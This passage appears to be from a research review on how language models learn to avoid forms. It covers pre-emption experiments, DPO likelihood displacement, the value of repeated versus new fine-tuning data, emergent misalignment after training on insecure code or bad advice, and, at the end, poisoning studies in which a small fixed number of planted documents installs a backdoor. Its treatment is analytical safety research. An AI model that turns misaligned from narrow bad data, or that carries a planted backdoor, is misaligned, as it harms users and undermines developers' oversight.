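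The 14 models tested ranged from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, and none had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gap averaged 2.41 bits for dative verbs that strongly favour one pattern, 1.12 for those with a weaker preference and 0.33 for those that alternate freely. The gaps also correlated at 0.79 with human preferences from a collection of 50,000 judgements. In the Pythia family, this correlation rose with model size, from 0.52 at 160 million parameters to 0.78 at 12 billion.

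Entrenchment could produce some of these results too, so Guo and colleagues compared 20 verbs that have a clear competitor with 20 that don't. A verb counted as having a clear competitor if a single equivalent pattern made up at least 60 per cent of its relevant uses, and as having none if no pattern exceeded 45 per cent or no clear equivalent existed. The two groups had almost the same average frequency, but in LLaMA-2 7B the gap was 2.36 bits for verbs with a competitor and 0.91 bits for verbs without one. Frequency alone should have produced similar gaps.

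The design follows an experiment with people in *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption* (Robenalt and Goldberg, 2015). A common verb sounded worse than a rare one in a new pattern only when people agreed on a better way to say the same thing. For example, "The magician disappeared the rabbit" sounded worse than "The magician vanished the rabbit". People had no agreed alternative for saying that a lifeguard "swam" or "backstroked" children to shore, and those two verbs sounded equally good.

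Guo and colleagues mistakenly credit this work to "Winkler et al. (2015)". The paper in their reference list is *The Impact of Attention on Judgments of Frequency and Duration*, by Winkler, Glauer and colleagues (2015), in which people estimated how often and for how long they had seen names and pictures, not verbs. Guo and colleagues also describe the human data as ratings of 24 causative verbs, whereas Robenalt and Goldberg's first experiment used 28 verbs in 14 pairs. These discrepancies don't change the measurements on the models, but they make the reported correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings hard to check.

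A bigger concern is that the score may not measure pre-emption at all. It counts how often a verb occurs in each pattern, but not how often a speaker could have chosen the other pattern and didn't. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a proxy. "Cable" and "telegraph", for example, had large gaps although people accept them in both patterns. This is probably because the words are old-fashioned and their uses in text are lopsided for reasons other than pre-emption. For causatives, the researchers put "made the window break" in a separate category, although in the child-language account this is the form that competes with "broke the window". Including it hardly changed the scores.

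The comparison of 2.36 with 0.91 bits has another weakness. The gap depends on the probabilities of both the usual form and the unusual one. A verb with no settled alternative has no highly probable sentence to compare against, so its gap will tend to be smaller even if the unusual form is just as unlikely.

### Tripling one form or the other

Guo and colleagues then changed the frequencies. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) for three epochs on 5,000 sentences per condition, with five random seeds per condition. The sentences used ten dative verbs that moderately favoured "to", as in "donated the paintings to the museum".

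| Fine-tuning data | Change in the gap (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Other verbs, balanced data | +0.03 |

Tripling the frequency of the usual form shifted the model's preference two and a half times as far as tripling that of the unusual form. Guo and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as a sign of pre-emption, in which an established form is especially able to suppress its rival. They argue that if models merely followed frequency, the two changes would have had equal and opposite effects.

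They also offer a less interesting explanation. GPT-2 had already learned from text in which the usual forms dominate, so more examples of those forms reinforced an existing preference, while more examples of the unusual forms went against it. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from pre-emption. Oddly, making the two forms equally frequent reduced the gap more than tripling the unusual form did. Perhaps the unusual form was so rare that it remained outnumbered even after tripling.

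### Removing the competitor before training

A model trained from scratch has no earlier preference to reinforce. Wang and colleagues therefore used controlled rearing, which means training new models on edited versions of the same text and comparing the results. Their text was 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, and each model had 115 million parameters. They reduced words to their dictionary forms, turning both "laughed" and "laughing" into "laugh", so that a model could combine the evidence from all forms of a word.

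They studied six verbs that don't normally take an object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". For each verb, they made two versions of the training text. From one they removed every use in the competing pattern, such as "made me laugh" or "let him sleep". From the other they removed the same number of other uses, such as "I laughed". For "laugh", they removed 99 of 1,781 uses from each version. Each verb was equally frequent in both versions, so its total frequency could not explain a difference between the models. They trained five models on each version, each with a different random seed, for a total of 60 models.

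The researchers first checked that models trained on the unedited text learned the restriction. These models favoured "make Mary laugh" over "laugh Mary", but favoured the form without "make" for "hit" and "push". Results for "break" and "roll" fell in between. The researchers then measured the surprisal of the error itself, using 100 sentences per verb, such as "Tommy laugh Mary".

Pre-emption predicts that removing the competing form will make the error more likely, but for most of the six verbs the error became less likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how similar the two patterns are, but not that they compete. Verbs such as "boil" occur in both, as in "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil". If a model has learned this connection, examples of "made me laugh" may also make "laughed me" more likely.

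They tested this suggestion while training models on the full text. Whenever a batch contained one of the six verbs in the competing pattern, they measured the surprisal of both forms before and after the update. Under pre-emption, the surprisal of "make Mary laugh" should fall while that of "laugh Mary" rises, but the two mostly rose or fell together.

The result changed when the researchers removed all 7,452 uses of the competing pattern, across all verbs, and compared the resulting models with models trained without the same number of other uses. The error was generally more likely in the models trained without the pattern, as pre-emption predicts, although the effect was weak. This may be partly because those models could no longer learn the connection between the patterns from verbs like "boil", but that can't be the whole explanation. For most of the six verbs, the effect was nearly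 as large when the researchers removed only the 4,675 competing uses of verbs that don't take an object, which left the examples with "boil" in place.

The order in which a model predicts words may be part of the explanation. After "Tommy", the words "make" and "laugh" compete for the same position, so each "Tommy make Mary laugh" raises the probability of "make" at the expense of every other verb. Removing 99 such sentences out of 7,452 would hardly affect this competition, but removing all of them would. If this is right, models receive some evidence against "laugh Mary" from the competing pattern, but it is spread across the whole vocabulary. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

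The experiment's limits also make "no pre-emption" too strong a conclusion. For some verbs the researchers removed only a small share of uses, such as 15 of 724 for "smile" and 0.4 per cent for "go". When they repeated the work without reducing words to dictionary forms, the effects for "smile" and "sneeze" reversed. They also assumed that every "made her laugh" competes with "laughed her", which may not be so. Both versions of the text contain the same number of uses of the verb, so comparing them can show whether competing uses have a special role. The comparison can't show whether total frequency matters, so it is no evidence for entrenchment.

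### Three ways to widen a gap

Wang and colleagues argue that the probability gap used by Guo and colleagues can give an "illusory picture" of pre-emption. Training on "made me laugh" will almost certainly make that phrase more probable, which widens the gap between the two forms even if the model has learned nothing about "laughed me".

Suppose a model assigns a surprisal of 8 bits to the usual sentence and 10 bits to the error before fine-tuning. The table shows three possible results of fine-tuning, all with the same gap between the two surprisals.

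| | Usual form (bits) | Error (bits) | Gap (bits) | Probability of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Only the usual form becomes likelier | 6.5 | 10 | 3.5 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Both become likelier | 6 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 724 |
| Only the error becomes less likely | 8 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 2,896 |

The gap grows by 1.5 bits in every row, but the error becomes less probable only in the last one. When both forms become more probable, the error ends up about 40 per cent more probable than at the start. Probabilities must sum to one, but the increase can come from any of the other sentences the model might have produced.

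When Wang and colleagues reanalysed their own models with the gap as the measure, the conclusion for "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" reversed, and these verbs appeared to show pre-emption. Yet the error itself was more likely in the models that had kept the competing form, as in the table's row where both forms gain.

The gap can still be used to calculate how often a speaker who has to choose between exactly these two sentences would choose the error, because that depends only on the sentences' relative probability. A gap of 2 bits means odds of 4 to 1, so the speaker would choose the error 20 per cent of the time. At 3.5 bits the odds are about 11 to 1 and the error rate is 8 per cent, in all three cases. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning results are good evidence that examples change which of two forms a model prefers, but not that the model has learned to reject the other form.

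### Passives that nobody has heard

Other studies with edited text show why replacing the gap with the probability of the error isn't enough. In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) studied English verbs that sound wrong in the passive. We say "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". They trained models on 100 million words of web text and measured the gap between active and passive versions of a sentence. The average gaps for each verb correlated at 0.91 with the gaps in human ratings.

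The researchers then edited the text so that ordinary verbs had the same ratio of active to passive sentences as verbs like "last". "Drop" originally occurred in 3,279 active and 1,146 passive sentences, and "last" in 723 active and 4 passive ones. They kept 3,253 of the active sentences with "drop" but only 18 of the passive ones, which gave both verbs a ratio of about 181 to 1. They made 12 such pairings and trained five models on each edited text. In every pairing the edited verb's gap widened, by 2 to 4 units of log-probability, while the gaps of other verbs showed no significant change. The edited verb's gap usually remained narrower than that of the verb it was matched to, so the ratio can't be the models' only evidence. Deleting passives also removes direct evidence that they are possible, which differs from adding evidence against them.

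Leong and Linzen avoided that problem in another experiment by inserting an invented verb in up to 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. The more often the verb occurred, the wider the gap between its active and passive forms became. They counted this as support for entrenchment, and by their measure it is. But while the gap widened, both active and passive sentences with the verb became more probable. After about 1,000 uses, these sentences were as probable as the same sentences with a real verb.

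A model gives a low probability to any sentence containing a word it has never seen. As it learns that the word is a verb, every use of the word becomes more probable, including uses that English speakers would reject. The rising probabilities therefore don't show that the models had learned to accept the passive, either. A fair test of avoidance has to separate this general familiarity from what the model learns about one pattern, so Wang and colleagues compared models that had seen the verb equally often.

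Leong and Linzen also examined meaning as a possible source of evidence. They expected a verb to form passives more easily if it occurred in sentences where somebody strongly affects somebody else, such as by robbing or frightening them. Putting verbs like "cost" and "resemble" into such sentences narrowed their gaps. With the invented verb, however, the gap was slightly wider in such sentences. Leong and Linzen had predicted the opposite, although they present this result as support.

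### When another form was expected

The competing form may count as evidence only in the right context. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, tested this with datives. They trained small models (8.4 million parameters) on about four million words of speech to children. They taught each model the invented verb "pilk" from a single sentence, adjusting only the numbers that represent the new word. They then measured the probability of "pilk" in the dative pattern the model had not seen it in, which avoids the problem with the gap.

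English speakers tend to put short, familiar things before long, new ones. "Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants" is therefore natural, but instead of "Jenny pilked a ball with stars to me", a listener might have expected "Jenny pilked me a ball with stars". Using "to" even there suggests that the verb doesn't allow the other pattern. Consistent with this, across many combinations of features, the models gave "pilked me a present" a lower probability after an example that used "to" where the other order would have been more natural.

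This looks like pre-emption from one sentence, but the evidence is indirect, because an awkward sentence may simply be a poor example for learning a new verb. Misra and Kim also found that, on average, an example with "to" raised the probability of sentences like "pilked me a present" by more than an example in that same pattern did, which matches earlier findings on how well children understand such sentences. In these models too, the competing form was overall positive evidence for the unseen pattern, and the context affected how much it helped.

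This could reconcile some of the results. Wang and colleagues removed all the competing uses of a verb, including those where nobody would have expected the other form. The effect of removing a few informative uses may have been hidden by the removal of many others that only taught the models that the patterns are related. To test this, researchers would have to remove only the sentences in which either form would have worked, as the experiments with invented languages did for people.

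Models can also use evidence other than sentence patterns. Misra and Kim's training text contained 26 verbs that occurred in only one of the two dative patterns. Twelve of them, such as "deliver", allow the other pattern in ordinary English, and fourteen, such as "say", resist it. The models accepted the unseen pattern more readily for verbs like "deliver" than for verbs like "say". Neither group had occurred in that pattern in the training text, so the models must have used something else about how the verbs are used.

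### Measuring a trained-in avoidance

Developers face the same measurement problem when they train a model to avoid something. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and trains the model to widen the gap in likelihood between them. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, DPO explicitly pushes against the rejected answer, but the gap can widen even while both answers become less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred answers lost much of their probability along with the rejected ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and derives mathematically that it should be worse when the model represents the two answers in similar ways.

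Similar answers can also become more likely together. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single update on one pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Answers similar in meaning also became more likely, while unrelated answers barely changed. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when the probabilities of "make Mary laugh" and "laugh Mary" rose and fell together, but in their case the model should have avoided the similar form, "laugh Mary".

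Suppose a developer wants a model to stop flattering users and fine-tunes it on examples of frank feedback. To tell whether the model has learned to avoid flattery, the developer needs to measure the probability of flattering answers before and after training, not just how much more probable frank answers are than flattering ones. The test should include flattery in several wordings, in case some have become more probable. A second model, fine-tuned for as many updates on good answers to unrelated requests, would show how much of any fall is due to the frank examples and how much to fine-tuning in general. Refusals need the same comparison, since a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request may share much of their wording and subject.

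## Is repeating an example worth as much as adding a new one?

A developer with 100 example refusals can train a model on them three times, or write 200 more and train on all 300 once. Both options take the same number of updates but may not teach the same thing. Repetition reliably makes a model reproduce a text exactly, but it is less clear whether it also helps with cases the model wasn't trained on. In pretraining, repeated text is worth much less than new text after a few passes, yet in one fine-tuning experiment, many passes over a small set worked far better than one pass over a large set.

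### Copies and recitation

Memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce a training text word for word, is the most direct effect of repetition. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured it in GPT-Neo, a family of models whose training text is public. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from that text and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Among passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times, the proportion reproduced rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies:

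proportion reproduced ≈ a + b × log(copies)

Each doubling therefore adds about the same amount. Going from 10 copies to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. One more copy is therefore worth about a tenth as much at 100 copies as at 10.

A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised it, with the largest model, at 6 billion parameters, reproducing 33 per cent of passages from a 50-token prompt and 65 per cent from a 450-token prompt. Few of the passages could be guessed without training on them, since a GPT-2 model trained on different text completed only 6 per cent, against 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

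The passages that people copy most often may also be the easiest to memorise, so these results could overstate the effect of copying. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by randomly choosing which texts to insert 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on ordinary web text containing these insertions, which included book passages, test questions and invented biographies. For biographies inserted 16 times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller of two collections supplied missing personal details with nearly 100 per cent accuracy when the prompt contained most of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name.

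The number of copies a model appears to need depends on how learning is measured. After four copies of a Wikipedia passage, this model assigned the passage a measurably higher probability, but exact recitation didn't increase until there were 16. On some test questions, a single copy was enough to improve accuracy, so a model can evidently learn something from a text long before it has seen enough copies to recite it.

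The timing of the copies matters too. For the smaller models, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training or only in the last. By the end of training, the models had forgotten the early texts, but they had memorised the late ones better than texts spread over the whole run. So the number of copies alone doesn't determine what a model memorises, even with the same training method.

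Repeating some of the data can also make a model learn less from the rest. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90 per cent were unique and 10 per cent copies of a smaller set. When that set was 0.1 per cent of the total and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well on new text as a model half its size. Repeating a larger set a few times or a tiny set very many times did little harm. The damage peaked in between, around when the model had nearly memorised the repeated text. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the model can memorise a set of this size, but only by using much of its capacity.

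Memorising particular texts did the most damage to a general skill, copying from the prompt. The researchers measured this skill by giving models the same paragraph 11 times in a row and recording how well they predicted it. With 3 per cent repeated data, the most harmful number of repeats reduced performance on this task to that of a model a third the size. The loss on ordinary text was equivalent to making the model at most 15 per cent smaller.

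### Reciting a fact and using it

A model that can recite a sentence may not be able to answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about some of those people, and asked about the rest. When each biography had appeared in only one wording, the models could reproduce it but not answer questions about the person. Models trained on several wordings of each biography, with the sentences in different orders, could usually answer them.

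Repeating the same wording more times would not have solved these models' problem, because a model can learn to predict a person's university from the exact words before it in a fixed text, without connecting the university to the person's name. When the wording and order vary, the name is the only reliable clue.

*Hubble* reports a similar but less consistent result. Wei and colleagues trained additional models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. When the number of repeats was high and the prompt gave only a name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on copies. But training on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't help a model answer the original questions.

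Repetition even made some answers worse. In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. The researchers inserted some questions in multiple-choice format and later tested the same questions as sentences with a gap. The models did worse on these than on questions they had never seen, and their accuracy fell further as the number of copies rose. They also did worse on near-identical versions of memorised questions. This resembles entrenchment in child language, but the evidence comes from only one kind of question. A model that has tied an answer to most of a sentence's words could also fail this way without learning anything about which formats are acceptable.

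Some examples fall between an exact copy and a new example. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes evidence that models assemble memorised passages from texts that only partly overlap. Near-copies can therefore contribute to both recitation and more flexible knowledge, as ten reworded refusals of the same request may do.

### What a second pass is worth

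In original training, researchers can put a price on repetition by asking how much new text would have achieved the same result. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for between 1 and 16 epochs. They defined the value of a repeated token as

value = (E − U) ÷ (D − U)

where U is the number of unique tokens, D is the number processed including repeats, and E is the number of new tokens that would have given the same loss on unseen text in one pass. A value of 1 means that repeats are as good as new text, and 0 means that they are useless.

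A second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new text. In a separate set of runs, a model with 1 billion parameters made four passes over 1 billion unique tokens, and each repeated token was worth an average of 0.59 new ones. The 3 billion repeated tokens were therefore worth about 1.8 billion new ones, which made the whole run equivalent to a single pass over 2.8 billion. Since 0.59 is an average over all the repeats, the fourth pass was worth less than that. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that had a one-pass run for comparison, the model ended up worse than after a single pass over the same text.

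*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) offers an explanation for this decline. The model keeps learning from repeated text, but repetition also adds an overfitting penalty, which grows faster than the number of repeats and is steeper for larger models and smaller datasets. At first, the benefit of repetition is greater than the penalty.

Chai and Xiong found that, for the same number of unique and repeated tokens, models did worse when the repeats came from fewer texts, and also when the models processed one portion of the data several times before moving to the next. A developer who doubles the number of refusals by copying should therefore probably copy each one once rather than copy a few many times, and should shuffle the copies through the training run.

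These figures can't simply be applied to fine-tuning. The researchers estimate that repeated tokens fall to half the value of new ones after about

2.7 × (tokens processed ÷ parameters)^0.24

epochs. In their runs, which used 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, this gives roughly 4 to 11 epochs. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses only 0.0003 tokens per parameter. The formula would then put the halfway point at 0.4 of an epoch, before any text had been repeated. A model that already knows the language and most of the facts isn't learning from its examples in the same way as one that starts from nothing.

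### Fewer examples and more passes

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested repetition directly in fine-tuning. They took models that had only been pretrained and taught them to reason at length before answering, using worked solutions written by stronger models. Every run in the table below had 51,200 updates, each computed from one example, but some runs used many examples and others repeated a few. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on two sets of competition mathematics problems and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

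| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo's accuracy was more than twice as high after training on 1,600 examples 32 times each as after training on 51,200 examples once. The learning rate can't explain the advantage, since the researchers had picked the one that worked best for the single pass. Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where the model could predict nearly every token of its training examples, because further repetition could then hardly change its weights. Further repetition harmed the smallest model.

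Much of the improvement came from Olmo finishing more of its answers. After one pass, it finished only 24 per cent of them before hitting the length limit, compared with about 89 per cent after 32 passes. On GPQA, a four-choice test, the one-pass model scored 11.5 per cent, less than half of what random guessing would give. If unfinished answers score nothing, that model was right in roughly seven of ten answers it completed, and the 32-pass model in about four of ten. This doesn't show that the one-pass model reasoned better, because it probably finished the easier problems. But the overall scores are weak evidence of whether repetition improved reasoning.

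The one-pass model processed 51,200 different endings, as many endings as every other model in the table, so it did not lack examples of how to finish. Repetition may have helped by making the model more confident at each step. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong at each token, it will get through a 10,000-token answer only 37 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 1 in 100,000 raises the success rate to 90 per cent. The models' predictions did become more confident with more passes, but Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause open.

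They suggest that the training drew out abilities the models already had. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, which supports this explanation. After 16 passes over 400 examples, Olmo scored 40.0 per cent on one set of mathematics problems when trained on wrong examples and 37.3 per cent when trained on correct ones, so it can't have been learning mainly which answers are correct. Repetition may be less effective at teaching a fact or skill that the model doesn't have.

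New examples also remained useful in this experiment, as long as they were good. With solutions from a strong model, raising the budget from 6,400 to 25,600 updates improved the best result, and the number of examples in the best run rose from 400 to 1,600. With solutions from a much weaker model, the best result got worse at the larger budget.

### A preference for fresh examples

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, recommended almost the opposite, adding new examples and stopping after about two epochs. They fine-tuned models on four tasks from business customers, including customer support and questions about documents. In the main experiment, they trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

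In every case, the loss on unseen examples of the same task was lowest after about two epochs and then rose. The researchers also compared repeated and new examples for the same amount of training, for instance by using 5,000 examples twice or 10,000 once. New examples gave a lower loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16 per cent on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss by about another 6 per cent.

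Repetition had a more worrying effect on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Qwen3-8B followed 78 per cent of these instructions before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on the support task, it followed 73 per cent at two epochs but only 34 per cent at eight. This was a severe case, but the score fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and task. It changed little on tasks where it was already low. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning did not reduce the decline.

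The conflict with Kopiczko and colleagues is smaller than the recommendations suggest, and much of it comes from the choice of measure. Loss on unseen examples is higher when a model gives the reference wording a low probability, even if the model's own answer would be just as good. In both studies this loss rose with repetition while performance on the task stayed level or improved. O'Neill and colleagues had a judge model score answers to the customer tasks, and the scores stayed level or rose through eight epochs. If Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen their models by loss on unseen examples, they too would have stopped early and missed most of the benefit.

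The fall from 73 to 34 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, either. Eight passes over 5,000 examples involve four times as many updates as two passes, and the researchers had no run of two passes over 20,000 different examples for comparison. In a single additional run of eight passes, they kept the learning rate constant instead of gradually lowering it as usual. The IFEval score was 15 per cent, compared with 39 per cent under the usual schedule. Both runs made eight passes, so the number of repeats can't explain the difference. Some of the damage seems to come from the total amount of training at a high learning rate.

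Kopiczko and colleagues did match the number of updates when they checked for forgetting. They found that many passes over 200 examples lowered MMLU scores less than one pass over a larger set. However, they scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer choices. A model could retain its knowledge of biology and still get worse at keeping to a word limit, so this result doesn't contradict the fall in IFEval.

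The tasks also required different things of the models. A model that can't finish an answer can gain a lot from further training on a few examples, while one that already performs a customer task well has little to gain and can still lose other abilities. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat Kopiczko and colleagues' runs with an instruction-following test added. For now, there is good evidence that repetition can strengthen a habit on new problems, but weaker evidence that it harms other abilities more than the same number of new examples would.

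### Misalignment that arrives late

More training can also change what a model generalises from its examples. In experiments on emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals during its single pass over the insecure code. They looked for the last saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code, and measured how much of the coding task it had learned.

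Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Including models that did so with only one seed, seven runs produced misalignment. In these runs, the last safe version had already learned an average of 93 per cent of the task of writing insecure code (range 75 to 100 per cent). DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe after 8 of about 40 updates, when it had processed about 1,000 examples and learned at least 93 per cent of the task with either seed. The remaining 4,000 or so examples made it misaligned but hardly improved its skill at the task.

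Every example in these runs was new, so the runs show an effect of more updates, not of repetition. A developer couldn't have prevented the misalignment by replacing repeated examples with new ones. To find out whether repetition makes the misalignment worse, researchers could train one model on 1,000 examples for five epochs and another on 5,000 examples for one epoch.

The size of the updates matters as well as their number. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they trained it on the same examples with 3 per cent of the default learning rate. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and preserved 97.7 per cent of the task performance. For the open models, a version counted as "safe" if the test found no significant increase in misalignment, so a small increase could have gone undetected.

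Misalignment sometimes appeared early. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, as measured by the same test, after learning on average only 39 per cent of the task. Stopping training early enough to avoid misalignment always meant losing more than 10 per cent of the task performance. Some of the unfinished sentences in the test concern human safety, so a model that has learned to give dangerous medical advice may complete them badly without having generalised far.

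Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that narrow learning and broad misalignment were hard to separate. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules while training a model on risky financial advice, but none produced a model that had learned the advice equally well and was much less misaligned.

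This could be compatible with the results for insecure code. Zhang and colleagues measured learning by the loss, which can keep falling after a model performs a task almost perfectly, while Schreiber and Goldstein measured success at the task, which has a maximum. A model that already writes insecure code nearly every time can still come to assign insecure code a higher probability, and the additional training may push its other behaviour in the same direction. If so, a developer who keeps training after the task score levels off risks changing the model's other behaviour for very little improvement on the task.

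### Variety at a fixed budget

The 200 new refusals in the opening example could all concern phishing emails, or they could cover many kinds of request. Children are more likely to extend a language pattern to new items when its type frequency (the number of different items they have heard in it) is higher. Small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, show a similar effect. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that as the number of different artificial prediction tasks in training grew, the networks consistently went from behaving as if they had memorised the tasks to behaving as if they had learned a general method.

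*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether variety also makes bad behaviour spread further. The experiment used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and bad examples from four domains: medicine, finance, extreme sports and code. The total amount of bad data stayed at 230,447 tokens. Nadaf trained one version of the model on a mixture of all four domains. For a second version, Nadaf trained a separate LoRA adapter on each domain's share of the data and added the four sets of weight changes together. Nadaf trained a third version on an equally varied mixture of harmless data.

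The main measure was the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The table shows how much this changed from the original model, and how much the log-probability of well-behaved answers to the same questions changed. The units are nats, the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits.

| | Misaligned answers | Well-behaved answers | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data, four domains mixed | +128.2 | +83.9 | +44.3 |
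| Four bad adapters added together | +115.6 | +62.1 | +53.5 |
| Harmless data, four domains mixed | +115.2 | +77.2 | +38.0 |

The mixture raised the probability of misaligned answers by about 13 nats more than either comparison, which Nadaf interprets as an effect of learning from several bad domains at once. But most of the rise also occurred with harmless data, and well-behaved answers became more probable too. The conclusion also depends on the measure, as in the studies of "laugh Mary". Measured by the gap between the two kinds of answer, the mixture produced less misalignment than the four separate adapters.

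The results from the model's actual answers are inconclusive. A judge rated 26.9 per cent of answers as misaligned after training on the four-domain mixture, compared with an average of 15.4 per cent after training on single domains. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). A mixture of only code and finance gave 41.0 per cent, so misalignment did not simply rise with the number of domains. The harmless mixture gave 1 per cent, so variety without bad advice did not cause the misalignment.

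Counting domains may also be the wrong way to measure variety. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing the format of the training prompts, but not their content, could greatly change how much misalignment they produced. Three of Nadaf's four domains are advice to people who ask for it and the fourth is code, so adding code changes the format as well as the subject. Individual examples also differ in their influence. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing a fifth of the bad examples either lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed. A mixture of four domains might do more harm than one domain because it happens to include more of the influential examples.

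Experiments on useful skills give somewhat better support for variety. *DIVE* (2026) trained models to use software tools such as search engines. Performance on unfamiliar tasks improved more when the training set stayed at 12,000 examples but expanded from one domain to four than when a set of research tasks grew from 12,000 to 48,000. Adding research tasks mainly made the models better at research tasks.

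The advantage was much smaller in *Forge* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on optimisation problems. Training on ten tasks gave a score of 53.6 on unfamiliar tests, compared with 53.0 for three tasks with 3.3 times as much data each. *Forge* presents this as evidence that variety matters more than quantity, but a difference of 0.6 points is also about what we would expect if neither mattered much.

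Adding variety does not always help. *MESA* (2026), a study of robot control, added ten demonstrations of each of 736 extra tasks, which used familiar actions with different objects, while keeping total computation the same. One of the two models improved from 42.2 to 54.4 per cent on a test of spatial generalisation, but neither improved consistently across the tests. When computation is fixed, training on extra tasks leaves less for the original ones, so the extra tasks have to be relevant enough to make up for the loss.

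*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) clarifies what relevant variety means. The researchers trained robots on eight tasks, using either one object in eight scenes or eight objects in one scene each. Varying the scenes worked 6.6 percentage points better in unfamiliar scenes, and varying the objects worked 9.4 points better with unfamiliar objects. This is what we would expect from type frequency, since a pattern should spread to new cases of the kind that varied in the examples, though robots are very different from chatbots. If refusals behave similarly, a hundred rewordings of a phishing request should mostly teach a model to recognise new wordings of that request. A developer who wants the model to refuse a request for a forged invoice would do better to include other kinds of fraud.

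## Is it the number of planted examples that matters, or their share of the data?

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 examples in a fine-tuning set teach an unwanted behaviour, and the developer, unaware of this, adds 99,000 good examples. The set still contains 50 planted examples, but their share has fallen from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Adding the good examples nearly solves the problem if what the model learns depends on the share of planted examples, but helps very little if it depends on their number.

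Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that the share of planted text matters, and that an attacker controls a fixed percentage, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, attacks become harder as training sets grow, because the attacker has to plant more text. In a set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues found instead that a small number of documents, nearly constant across training set sizes, can plant a simple backdoor. Other effects of bad data seem to depend more on its share. Much of the difference is due to whether the clean data teach the model anything that conflicts with the planted examples.

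### The same 250 documents at every size

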